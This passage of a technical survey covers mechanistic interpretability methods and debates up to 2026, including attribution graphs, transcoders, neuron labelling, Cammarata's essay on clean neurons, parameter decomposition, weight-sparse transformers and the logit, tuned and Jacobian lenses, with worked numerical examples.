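Lindsey and colleagues informally estimate that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They report that the published examples come from these successes.

Many failures come from holding the attention patterns fixed. A graph can show that information moved from one token to another, but not why a head attended to the source token. Ameisen and colleagues give the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model continues with "Sally". An induction head would find the right word by attending to the token that followed "Aunt" earlier in the prompt. The graph shows only that the second "Sally" came from the first. Ameisen and colleagues admit that older methods could do better than this.

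The problem is more serious when nobody already knows the mechanism. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for text that follows "(b)". It left out how the model identified 1945 as correct. Further manual analysis found three features that seem to mark correct answers, but how they guide attention is largely a guess.

Error nodes can also hide the explanation for a model's behavior. Haiku refused a malware request written with scrambled spelling and capitalization. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal to its source. This limits the method's use in safety work, where the model's responses to unusual inputs are often the ones that most need explaining.

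Graphs also leave out inactive features, although a feature's inactivity can matter. Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which other features suppress when it recognises a name. Comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin" revealed these features. Because they are suppressed when the prompt is about Jordan, someone with only the Jordan graph would have had no reason to look for them.

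Transcoders also have some of the same faults as SAEs. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them. They found none, and individual features became narrower as the transcoder grew.

### Testing the individual steps

The interventions above test a few selected paths. Ameisen and colleagues also tested the 2025 method more broadly by ablating features one at a time and measuring how much later features changed. The graph's influence scores ranked these effects fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.72.

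A stricter test compared the effects of making the same change in the repaired replacement and in the original model. One layer later, the two models' activations had shifted in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), with a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The disagreement grew over further layers, and the size of the effects became especially unreliable. Larger transcoders did worse on this measure.

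In an attribution graph, a single arrow over a short distance is more trustworthy than a long chain of arrows. The case studies don't fully test the chains, because researchers usually changed whole groups of features and used the range of layers with the strongest effect, whereas a graph's predictions are much more detailed.

### Replications and other models

Researchers can check the method by applying it to a mechanism they already understand and comparing the graph with an independent answer. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for training cross-layer transcoders, cites a replication of this kind by Merullo, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire. In 2024, Dunefsky and colleagues similarly applied transcoders to GPT-2 small's known circuit for comparing years. The "Aunt Sally" prompt is another such check, and the graph missed the mechanism there.

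Outside researchers could do much more with attribution graphs after May 2025, when Decode Research and participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme released free software for making them. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), the software works on popular open models, and users can explore the results on a website.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) applied the tools to Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and concluded that the kind of planning seen in the rhyming example develops as models grow. It used one ordinary transcoder per layer and kept only the 7,500 most influential features. Generating a graph took seconds for the smallest model and a minute or two for the largest.

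Claims about planning also have clearer standards now. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes two conditions that Hanna and Ameisen set for planned rhymes. The model must represent the word before writing it, and this representation must causally affect which word the model writes. Ameisen led the original work on circuit tracing, so this isn't a fully independent test.

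Other groups have extended the method beyond text. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trained transcoders for a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model that accepts images, and human experts derived the final circuits from the graphs. *DifFRACT* (2026) applied circuit tracing to FLUX.1, which generates images. In all six settings it compared, transcoders balanced sparsity and accuracy about as well as SAEs or slightly better, which agrees with the 2024 result on language models.

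Ameisen and colleagues found no automatic method that could produce all the supernodes they needed, but *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) makes some progress by using a language model to group and label the features. The paper reports useful labels but calls the procedure naive because it ignores where each feature is active and how influence flows between features. Faster labelling makes it practical to search many graphs for interesting behaviour, but automatic labels need the same causal tests as those written by people.

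### Same meaning, different features

If a feature describes a step in the model's reasoning, rewording a sentence without changing its meaning should usually leave the feature active. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this on SAEs and ordinary transcoders for five small open models. They compared the 20 strongest features before and after a change, using the Jaccard index:

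J = number of features in both lists / number of features in either list

Identical lists score 1, and lists with nothing in common score 0. If two lists of 20 features share 15, they contain 25 different features between them, so J = 15/25 = 0.6. If they share 10, J = 10/30 = 0.33.

The three levels of rewording were replacing one word with a synonym, replacing every content word before the word under study, and having a language model rephrase the sentence. The table gives averages over layers.

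| Model and tool | One synonym | All content words | Rephrased sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B, transcoder | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, transcoder | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| GPT-2, SAE | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |

A score of 0.31 means the lists share only nine or ten of their 20 features. The drops of 73% and 95% that Ladner and Althoff highlight come from the worst layers of GPT-2's SAE, which did much worse than the transcoders.

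However, these scores describe a worst case that may not match any real sentence, and ordinary paraphrases could change the features much less. For each sentence, the researchers recorded the range of every entry of the activation across the paraphrases, then searched within those ranges for the point where the features changed most. If two wordings produce activations of (1, 0) and (0, 1), for example, the search can also include (1, 1), which neither wording produces.

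The same applies to the paper's most striking example, a request about how to "culture" a sample with laboratory equipment. Biology-related features disappeared from the eight strongest features, which could mislead someone relying on those eight to detect dangerous requests. But the researchers had searched specifically for a point that suppressed the biology features. Changing "someone" to "somebody" only helped define the area they searched.

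Ladner and Althoff also note that the underlying model changed its next-token prediction on 21% of the single-synonym paraphrases. If the model processes two wordings differently, an accurate tool should show different features, so a low Jaccard index can reflect an unreliable tool, an unstable model or both.

The researchers measured how far each tool's output can differ from what it is meant to reproduce. A verification program calculated an upper limit on the difference that holds for every activation in the chosen range, including those that no search has tried. The limits were large and tended to grow in later layers. Retraining GPT-2's layer-6 SAE with this limit as part of its loss lowered the limit by about 90%, but only two or three of the 20 strongest features were then guaranteed to stay in the top 20. When the researchers allowed only very small changes to the activations, retraining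 nearly tripled the limit.

None of these tests used cross-layer transcoders or complete attribution graphs. In a graph, error nodes would make up for a poor reconstruction on each wording, but they wouldn't keep the same features active from one wording to the next. A more direct test would be to draw graphs for many real paraphrases that leave the model's answer unchanged, and count how often the main path stays the same.

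## Neurons and weights as alternatives to learned features

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders both add a learned dictionary to a model, and many of the faults described in the last two sections come from that dictionary. Researchers accepted these faults because they thought the model's own neurons were unworkable as units of analysis. By 2026 some had changed their minds about neurons, while others were decomposing the weights instead of the activations, and researchers still don't agree on which basic unit to use.

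### The car-and-cat neuron

The Circuits thread began with neurons. Its first article, *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), examined InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google built in 2014, and found many neurons that looked promising as units of analysis. A later article, *Curve Detectors*, sorted images by how strongly they activated the neurons that respond to curves. It concluded that these neurons have no meaningful second function, because even the weak activations came from edges and angles, which resemble curves.

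Neuron 4e:55, by contrast, responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues also found a clean car detector whose output the next layer spread over neurons that mainly detected dogs. This was better evidence than one odd neuron, because the network seemed to be storing the car feature in spare capacity, as the superposition hypothesis would predict.

Bricken and colleagues still used the same neuron as an example in 2023, when they argued for sparse autoencoders. They also pointed to a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

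### Scoring an explanation

In May 2023, OpenAI tried to label every neuron in GPT-2 XL automatically (*Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues). GPT-4 wrote a description of each neuron, then used it to predict the neuron's activation on each token, on a scale from 0 to 10. Each description was scored by the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Cunningham and colleagues later used the same kind of score in their SAE work.

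Suppose a neuron responds at strength 10 to both cats and cars, but its description mentions only cats. In a passage of five tokens, the third refers to a cat and the fifth to a car. The real activations are (0, 0, 10, 0, 10) and those predicted from the description are (0, 0, 10, 0, 0), which gives a score of 0.61. If the neuron responds to cars at a strength of only 2, the same description scores 0.98. A description can therefore score highly even if it omits a weak second meaning.

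Of 307,200 neurons, only 5,203 (1.7%) had a description that scored above 0.7, which corresponds to about half of the variance. When Bills and colleagues scored the descriptions on random passages only, 732 neurons scored above 0.7. A low score could mean that a neuron has no simple meaning, as many readers thought, but it could equally come from a poor description or from GPT-4 failing to apply a good one.

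Transluce, a non-profit research lab, improved both steps. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, labelled all 458,752 MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B. These neurons differ from the ReLU neurons described earlier:

activation = SiLU(a·z) × (b·z), where SiLU(x) = x·σ(x)

Here z is the MLP's input, and a and b are learned. If a·z is 3 and b·z is −2, the activation is 2.86 × −2, or about −5.7. Such a neuron's activation can be strongly negative or strongly positive, so researchers describe its two "poles" separately. One neuron's activation was most negative on texts about the Pacific Northwest and most positive on words such as "eastern".

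For each pole, a language model wrote 25 candidate descriptions, a second model scored them, and the highest-scoring one was kept. Generating many candidates helped, as one neuron shows. It was active on capitalised legal text, a Russian sentence, a software bug report and some Italian about black holes. Four of the five published descriptions scored between 0.01 and 0.28. The fifth, which said that the active tokens were fragments like "ab", "LAB" and "НАБ", scored 0.86.

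The average score was 0.61, compared with 0.55 for descriptions written by a person. The scoring model had learned from machine-written descriptions, which may have raised their scores. OpenAI used a different scoring model, so 0.61 is not directly comparable with the 2023 results. The test passages were the 20 that activated the neuron most strongly, plus five random ones. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a neuron can influence an answer at more moderate activations, which its description may not cover.

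### Circuits made of neurons

A neuron can be useful in a circuit whether or not anyone can describe it. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, so a circuit made of neurons doesn't need many more components than one made of features. On a standard test of subject–verb agreement, around a hundred neurons were enough to control the model's answers. The researchers also traced the Dallas, Texas, Austin example through neurons and found small groups that represented the step from a city to its state. Two of the four authors also worked on the Transluce descriptions.

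This removes one of the main practical reasons for training a dictionary. A circuit of neurons has no reconstruction error and needs no error nodes, because the neurons are the model's own parts.

*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) searched Llama 3.1 8B for small groups of neurons without choosing the behaviours first. It found thousands, including groups for grammatical agreement, fixed phrases, copying and arithmetic. On 10.3% of new prompts, a group of at most 128 neurons (under 1% of a layer) passed tests of both necessity and sufficiency within at least one layer. This is encouraging for some behaviours, but on most prompts no group that small passed.

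### "Neural Networks Are Already Clean"

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata published a 26,000-word essay under this title. He had worked on both the Circuits thread and OpenAI's neuron labels, and had since joined Goodfire. *I Can See Everything*, by thezvi, quotes the essay at length. Cammarata's argument has a historical premise, an empirical premise and a forecast.

**Researchers may have misread the famous neurons.** Cammarata now thinks neuron 4e:55 detects a V shape, which a cat's pointed face shares with the front of a car seen at an angle. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, it also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes suppress it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it doesn't respond to a dobermann's face. The old label, "cats and cars",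 gives no reason to expect a response to a pool table, so the V-shape reading is more than a new label. Cammarata reports over a hundred similar neurons in InceptionV1, each for a pose that cars, dogs and other objects can share. If he is right, they weaken the older evidence that the network stores cars among its dog neurons.

He proposes "recursive generalization" to explain neurons that really do respond to different things. One language neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which no longer contains "iy". Each step follows from the one before, whereas superposition would put unrelated things together because they rarely occur at the same time.

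A comment on the Alignment Forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* had made a similar point with an imaginary neuron that tracks entropy. The neuron's activation rises when a system gets warmer and also when two gases mix, so an observer who had never heard of entropy would call it polysemantic.

The first premise is plausible for 4e:55, though the essay was revised on 30 October to say that the neuron does still detect cats and cars. The premise is less plausible for the network as a whole. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used SAEs to split some of the model's polysemantic neurons into cleaner features, and found curve detectors that no single neuron provides. This isn't decisive either, since SAEs also tend to split things that belong together, and the angle of a curve varies continuously.

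Cammarata's preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B suggest that current tools can explain most neurons. He estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. He reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters and plans to give details in a companion paper.

Hindustan Times compares two figures for the same model, GPT-2 XL. In 2023, 1.7% of its neurons had a description that predicted their activations with a correlation above 0.7. Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons. The sample is large enough, with a margin of about four percentage points either way, but the two percentages measure different things because the new one is based on a judgement about meaning rather than a test of prediction. thezvi makes the same objection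 to comparing 1.7% with 90%, which also involves a change of model.

Cammarata compares interpretability to a jigsaw puzzle, where each piece placed limits which pieces can fit beside it. He therefore expects understanding a whole network to be easier than picking out one vague concept, such as deception, from among unexplained neurons. Larger models should help because their neurons are more specialised. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* reports that he expects AI agents to do much of the work. He calls the strongest version of this idea, that such automated work might be most of what interpretability needs, "highly speculative".

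Labelling neurons is affordable. Choi and colleagues paid about $0.046 per neuron, so labelling ten million would cost about $460,000. Checking the labels is harder, because a capable model can find a theme in almost anything. The Hyperdimensional essay gives the example of an imaginary neuron for red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, which all turn out to be made in Italy. The example is meant to show that a hidden theme may exist, but it also shows how easily someone could invent one.

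### What the replies dispute

Some early readers called the essay a major moment in scientific history. thezvi quotes one observer who noticed that the excitement came largely from OpenAI employees who don't work on interpretability, while interpretability researchers thought the essay was fine.

*Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, reports the main objections. Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, which does theoretical work on AI safety, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. He thought the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Cammarata has said that some readers took his claims too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still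 an open question.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting, but it did not change his views significantly. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that he thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. He also worries about combinations of neurons, since one for pointed objects might mean something quite different when one for socks is also active.

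Much of the disagreement comes from what each figure counts.

| Source | Model | What the figure counts | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bills and colleagues | GPT-2 XL | Neurons whose description scored above 0.7 | 1.7% |
| Cammarata | GPT-2 XL | Sampled neurons with one main meaning | about 70% |
| Cammarata | Qwen3-32B | Neuron poles with one main job | about 90% |
| *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery* | Llama 3.1 8B | New prompts where a small group of neurons passed both tests | 10.3% |
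| Hilton | Top models | Inner workings that researchers understand | under 0.01% |

Cammarata's and Hilton's claims can both be true, because Cammarata counts parts that have a recognisable meaning and Hilton is talking about how the parts work together. There is no standard unit for measuring how well that is understood, so 0.01% is probably best read as "almost nothing". Suppose a behaviour depends on 100 neurons, roughly the number in the agreement circuit, and researchers have a 90% chance of understanding each one, independently of the others. Their chance of understanding all 100 is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%, and even at 97% per neuron it would be only about 5%. A partly understood circuit can still be useful, but the percentage of understandable neurons overstates how much of a behaviour anyone can explain.

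Finding that each neuron had exactly one meaning wouldn't rule out superposition either. The 458,752 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B all write to a residual stream with 4,096 entries, one for every 112 neurons, so their output directions have to overlap.

### An experiment that could decide

A test of the claim that most neurons have one meaning needs a control. Researchers could mix the passages that most strongly activate two unrelated neurons and present them as if they came from a single neuron. Judges who don't know which neurons are real would then look for one main meaning in each set of passages. If they found one for 90% of the real neurons and only 5% of the fakes, Cammarata's second premise would be well supported. If they found one for 60% of the fakes, Nanda's complaint about loose definitions would be justified.

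The larger claim needs a test of the whole model. One could write down a description of every neuron, use the descriptions alone to predict activations on new text, and run the model with the predicted values in place of the real ones. The useful number is

share recovered = (loss with averages − loss with predictions) / (loss with averages − original loss)

where "averages" means that every neuron always has its average activation. If the three losses are 6, 3 and 2, the share is (6 − 3)/(6 − 2) = 75%. That sounds high, but a much weaker model might also have a loss of 3, so one would have to compare the result with smaller models too. A model that kept nearly all its ability would support Cammarata's most optimistic reading. A collapse would support Hilton, even if every individual description sounded right.

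Cammarata's account of neurons makes such a test more important. He now sees a neuron less as a detector than as a gate that controls what passes through the network, and writes that "monosemanticity is almost the wrong question". A list of the texts that activate a neuron can't establish what it lets through.

### Splitting the weights into parts

Parameter decomposition divides a model's weights into components and analyses those instead of neurons or learned features. Each component should carry out one piece of the computation and may involve many neurons. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, introduced the method in January 2025 in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. Several of them later continued the work at Goodfire.

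The method writes the model's weights as a sum, W = W₁ + W₂ + W₃ + …, and trains the components towards three objectives:

- **Faithfulness:** the components must add up to the original weights.
- **Minimality:** as few components as possible should be needed to reproduce the model's output on any one input.
- **Simplicity:** each component should be as simple as possible, which in practice means a matrix of low rank.

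A small matrix shows why faithfulness alone isn't enough. Suppose W doubles the first number in a list of two and triples the second. With rows separated by semicolons, it can be split in these two ways, among many others:

(2, 0; 0, 3) = (2, 0; 0, 0) + (0, 0; 0, 3)

(2, 0; 0, 3) = (1, 1; 1, 1) + (1, −1; −1, 2)

Both sums are exact. The first split corresponds to the description "double this, triple that". On the input (1, 0), it needs only its first component, because the second component returns zero. The second split needs both components, which return (1, 1) and (1, −1), to get the correct answer of (2, 0). It is also less simple, because one of its components has rank two.

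The 2025 paper tested the method on toy models with known mechanisms, including a model with superposition. The method recovered those mechanisms but needed a lot of compute and was sensitive to its settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, from Goodfire in June 2025, reduced the compute needed. It limits each component to a single rank-one matrix and trains a small network to predict how much each component matters on an input. Training then randomly weakens components with low predicted importance and penalises any resulting change in the output.

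By November 2025 the approach had reached GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million parameters. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Riggs) found components there for concepts such as golf and basketball. Finding some recognisable components falls well short of decomposing the whole model, and GPT-2 small is tiny compared with current models.

### Training models with few connections

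OpenAI took the opposite approach in November 2025 and trained new models to be easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues forced most of the weights to be exactly zero throughout training, so that each neuron had only a few connections. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

They then gave the models simple tasks in the programming language Python and removed the parts of each model that a task didn't need. One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The remaining circuit uses two neurons in an early MLP and one attention head in a later layer. The first neuron responds to any quotation mark. The second is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. The head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal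 to the end of the string, where it determines the model's answer.

Another circuit estimates how deeply brackets are nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the text so far. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a long text would dilute this average, and they made the model fail in this way. This is the same kind of test as repeating both names in the Mary-and-John prompts.

Across these simple tasks, circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than circuits in ordinary models with a similar loss. An ordinary model's connections may therefore be hard to follow even when most of its neurons have a recognisable meaning.

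At a fixed size, a sparser model has smaller circuits but predicts text less well. Making the model larger improves this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as an ordinary model of the same ability, so companies are unlikely to build commercial assistants this way. Gao and colleagues have also trained sparse models to match the activations of existing ordinary ones, though the results are preliminary. This would avoid the loss of capability, but as with transcoders, researchers would have to show that the readable model computes its answers in the same way as the original.

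## Translating internal states into words, 2020 to 2026

Neurons, dictionary features and weight components need labels before a person can read them. Other tools turn an activation directly into words, using the language model's existing vocabulary. The oldest takes a single line of arithmetic. Some later ones answer questions in full sentences, which makes them easier to use but makes it harder to tell whether an answer came from the activation.

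### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens comes from *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020), a blog post about GPT-2. It applies the model's usual output step, including the final rescaling (norm) and the unembedding matrix U, to the residual stream h at an earlier layer:

lens(h) = softmax(U · norm(h))

Suppose the stream has two entries, and the rows of U are (1, 0) for "Rome" and (0, 1) for "Italy". Ignoring the rescaling, a middle-layer state of (1, 2) gives logits of 1 and 2, so the lens ranks "Italy" first, with a probability of 73%. If the final state is (3, 2), the model outputs "Rome", and it seems to have computed the country before the city.

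This only works if the middle layer uses the same coordinates as the last one. If it stored the same content with the entries exchanged, as (2, 1), the lens would wrongly put "Rome" first. Belrose, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, added a learned correction at each layer:

lens(h) = softmax(U · norm(Ah + b))

The matrix A can undo a change of coordinates, and b is a fixed offset. Training adjusts both so that the lens matches the model's final prediction. Belrose and colleagues found that the logit lens gave no plausible predictions for models such as BLOOM and GPT-Neo. With the correction, the predictions usually converged smoothly, layer by layer, on the final one.

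But a lens trained to predict the answer may show the answer too early. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) compared several lenses on a prompt that requires the model to think of Mars and then its colour. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the model onwards, and "Mars" appeared only lower in its rankings.

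In roughly the first third of the model, the tuned lens hardly used the activation. It predicted better than the logit lens there because of b, an offset that is identical for every input. When the researchers removed b, the two lenses gave almost the same output. Even this simple translator could score well by reproducing what models tend to output.

### A language model as the translator

A ranked list of single tokens is a limited description. Patchscopes, from January 2024, produces sentences instead. It patches an activation into a second prompt, such as "Tell me about x", at the position of x, and the model continues the text as if x were whatever the activation represents.

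LatentQA, from December 2024, fine-tunes a language model to answer questions about activations. Activation oracles, from December 2025, extend this approach with more varied training. A related method, the natural-language autoencoder, describes an activation in text and then reconstructs the activation from that text alone. Gurnee and colleagues note that such tools can express phrases and relationships that a list of tokens cannot. These tools also take much more compute to run and have a greater risk of confabulation, which means producing descriptions with no basis in the activation.

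Suppose an activation represents the Colosseum but not its location. If researchers ask the translator which city the text is about, it may output "Rome" because its own weights encode where the Colosseum is. This correct answer doesn't show that the original model had computed the city by that layer. The translator's answer can also come from the question alone. If most of its training examples for "Is the model hiding something?" had the answer "yes", it might output "yes" for any activation.

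One control is to repeat the question with activations from unrelated prompts. If the translator outputs "Rome" for 80 of 100 Colosseum activations and 5 of 100 unrelated ones, the activation clearly affects the answer. If it outputs "Rome" for 75 of the unrelated ones, most of its answers don't depend on the activation. This control can't show whether "Rome" was in the activation or whether the translator found only the Colosseum there and supplied "Rome" from its own training. To test that, researchers need a fact the translator couldn't have learned, such as a code word that they have trained into the model under study and that appears in no prompt.

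They can also change the activation and check whether the original model behaves differently. The translator has no part in that result.

Agreement between two tools is weaker evidence. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), Neel Nanda gives some weight to agreement between natural-language autoencoders and the newest lens, but points out that both rely on the structure of the model's embeddings. He isn't confident enough in the autoencoders to treat their descriptions as the truth.

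### The Jacobian lens

Anthropic announced that lens in July 2026, in *A global workspace in language models*. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, is nearly as simple as the logit lens but corrects for changes of coordinates without training on the model's answers. For each layer, the calculation has three steps:

1. Run the model on a text and find how a small change to each entry of the stream, at one position, would change each entry of the final stream at that position and all later ones. The table of these effects is called a Jacobian.
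2. Average the tables over all positions in the text.
3. Average again over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each.

The result is one matrix J for the layer, and the lens is

lens(h) = softmax(U · norm(Jh))

If J leaves every vector unchanged, this is the logit lens. In the toy example with swapped entries, J would swap them back, turning (2, 1) into (1, 2), and the lens would correctly rank "Italy" first.

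The averaging matters because an activation can affect the output in ways specific to one text. A small push towards "Italy" makes "Rome" more likely if the text asks for a capital, but in most texts it should mainly make the model more likely to say "Italy" at some point. The average mostly keeps the general effect, so the top words are those the activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later, in a typical context.

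Gurnee and colleagues tested the lenses on six sets of prompts in which the model had to work out a known concept that appeared neither in the prompt nor as the next token. The J-lens found these concepts more reliably than the logit lens and the tuned lens on all six sets, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two. It needed only ten texts to beat both. The tuned lens found almost nothing on the two sets where the next token was a full stop or a line break.

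The J-lens was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token. The researchers regard this as a strength because they want to see the model's intermediate steps.

### Swapping a spider for an ant

Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers "8". In the middle layers, the J-lens shows "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. To test whether the model uses this concept, the researchers measured how strongly the activation pointed along the J-lens vectors for "spider" and "ant", then swapped the two values and left the rest of the activation unchanged. After the swap, the model answered "6".

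Swapping the intermediate concept in 50 two-step questions of this kind produced the answer that matched the new concept 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. One objection is that the vector for "spider" might already contain some of "8". If so, swapping the intermediate and swapping the answer should take effect at the same depth. The intermediate swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth.

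The swaps show that J-lens vectors can influence the answer, but other directions might do so equally well. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues had to separate the part of an activation that belongs to the J-lens vectors from the rest. There are more of these vectors than entries in the stream, so enough of them can usually reproduce any activation. They therefore defined the J-space as the set of activations that can be made by adding positive amounts of only a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25. The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the model's activations, after subtracting what the same number of random directions would explain.

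The researchers then built concept vectors by averaging activations, without using the J-lens, and split each vector into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. In the first test below, they asked the model to think of an item, such as a sport, and name it. In the second, they asked it two-step questions.

| What the researchers swapped | New item among the model's top five words | New answer ranked first |
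|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| Part of the concept's vector inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space values held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The part inside the J-space accounted for only about 6–7% of the concept vectors' variance in the first test and 10–15% in the second, but it had most of the effect. The first result is partly expected, because the researchers chose J-lens vectors for their effect on the words a model says. The two-step result is better evidence, since the model never says the intermediate concept. The last row suggests that even the part outside the J-space acts mostly by changing the J-space in later layers.

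### Tasks that bypass the J-space

Some tasks hardly depend on the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When they asked the model to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The word "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens during both tasks, so a word can appear there without affecting the task. The pattern was consistent, but the full test covered only eight passages.

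Removing the ten strongest J-lens vectors at every position also affected some tasks much more than others. The heaviest version reduced accuracy on two-step questions to almost zero but barely affected multiple-choice tests or judging whether a text was positive or negative. Performance on maths problems fell much less when the model could write out its working, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

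The model can also place a concept in the J-space on request. When it was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" rose to the top of the J-lens. Telling the model to ignore a concept made the concept more visible than not mentioning it, but less visible than telling the model to think about it. These results are weaker evidence of deliberate control than they seem, because just mentioning a concept could have almost as much effect as asking the model to focus on it.

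### A workspace, and what it says about consciousness

The paper's title refers to global workspace theory, an account of consciousness in the human brain. It holds that many specialised processes run in parallel outside awareness, and that information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that other processes can use. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the J-space plays a similar role. Its contents are available for report and reasoning, and its capacity is limited. When the model processed a list of unrelated words, only about six appeared in the J-lens at a time. MLP layers amplified J-lens vectors up to about ten times as strongly as random directions, which is consistent with many parts of the model using them.

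The claim is about access consciousness, which means that information is available for reasoning, speech and action. The paper's title suggests a stronger claim, but the researchers take no position on whether language models have subjective experience, and they don't claim that a transformer reproduces the whole workspace the theory describes. In the brain, the workspace relies on signals that loop back to earlier areas, while a transformer passes information through its layers once for each token.

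In one experiment, the researchers asked models to describe their stream of consciousness with part of the J-space removed. The answers stayed fluent but used much less language about feeling and experience. Descriptions of other people's experiences also became more mechanical, so the J-space may support a way of writing about anyone's experience. The experiment doesn't show that the models' original descriptions of themselves were accurate.

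Anthropic invited outside responses and introduced them in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Two of the commentators, Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, helped develop the version of global workspace theory that inspired much of the work. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they explain that Anthropic was still revising its report while they wrote, partly in response to their questions. Nanda, another commentator, said the paper had not changed his views on consciousness much. *J-Space*, an article that reproduces a small example on an open model, concludes that the findings show neither that Claude has subjective experiences nor that it lacks them.

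### Replications and criticism since July

Nanda's review also contains the most detailed replication. He and two researchers he supervises, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, built a J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, from 25 texts. He considers the core claims replicated, but the results were mixed. Tests with several languages and with misspelt words succeeded. Swapping a concept had a weak but positive effect on what the model said it was thinking of. The poetry and arithmetic tests failed, possibly because of mistakes in the replication or because Qwen is a weaker model.

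On two-step questions, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. So the Qwen results don't rule out the objection that the intermediate concept's vector already contains some of the answer. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and used pairs such as France and Paris, whose vectors may be closely related. That is plausible, but confirming it would require a test with harder questions.

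Qwen's vocabulary has single tokens for some Chinese phrases, including one for "what does it mean". The team also found that these tokens appeared in the J-lens on puns, poems and other ambiguous sentences. Subtracting their vectors made the model more likely to miss a pun or stop rhyming. The researchers call this result preliminary, and steering can also cause such failures by damaging the model.

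Other people can now try the method easily. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring models' internals, hosts J-lenses for open models, and *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* provides them for eight models, along with a variant that calculates the effects differently. In an amateur test on two versions of GPT-2, a small model, the J-lens did worse than the logit lens even at predicting words several tokens ahead, which its design should favour.

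Two mathematical papers examine what the averaging selects. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) shows that it favours directions whose effects are large and consistent across contexts. It also shows that such a direction may explain almost any share of the activation's variance, so a word at the top of the list may describe only a small part of what the activation contains. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) finds that the strongest effects are concentrated in certain pairs of positions, including each position paired with its own output, and proposes discarding the weaker pairs as noise.

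The J-lens is one fixed matrix per layer, so it can't generate a made-up explanation, but its output can still mislead. Gurnee and colleagues report that they can't make sense of some of its top words. It also has no entry for a concept that needs several tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. Nanda expects many false positives, both from noise in the average and from people reading too much into a list of words.

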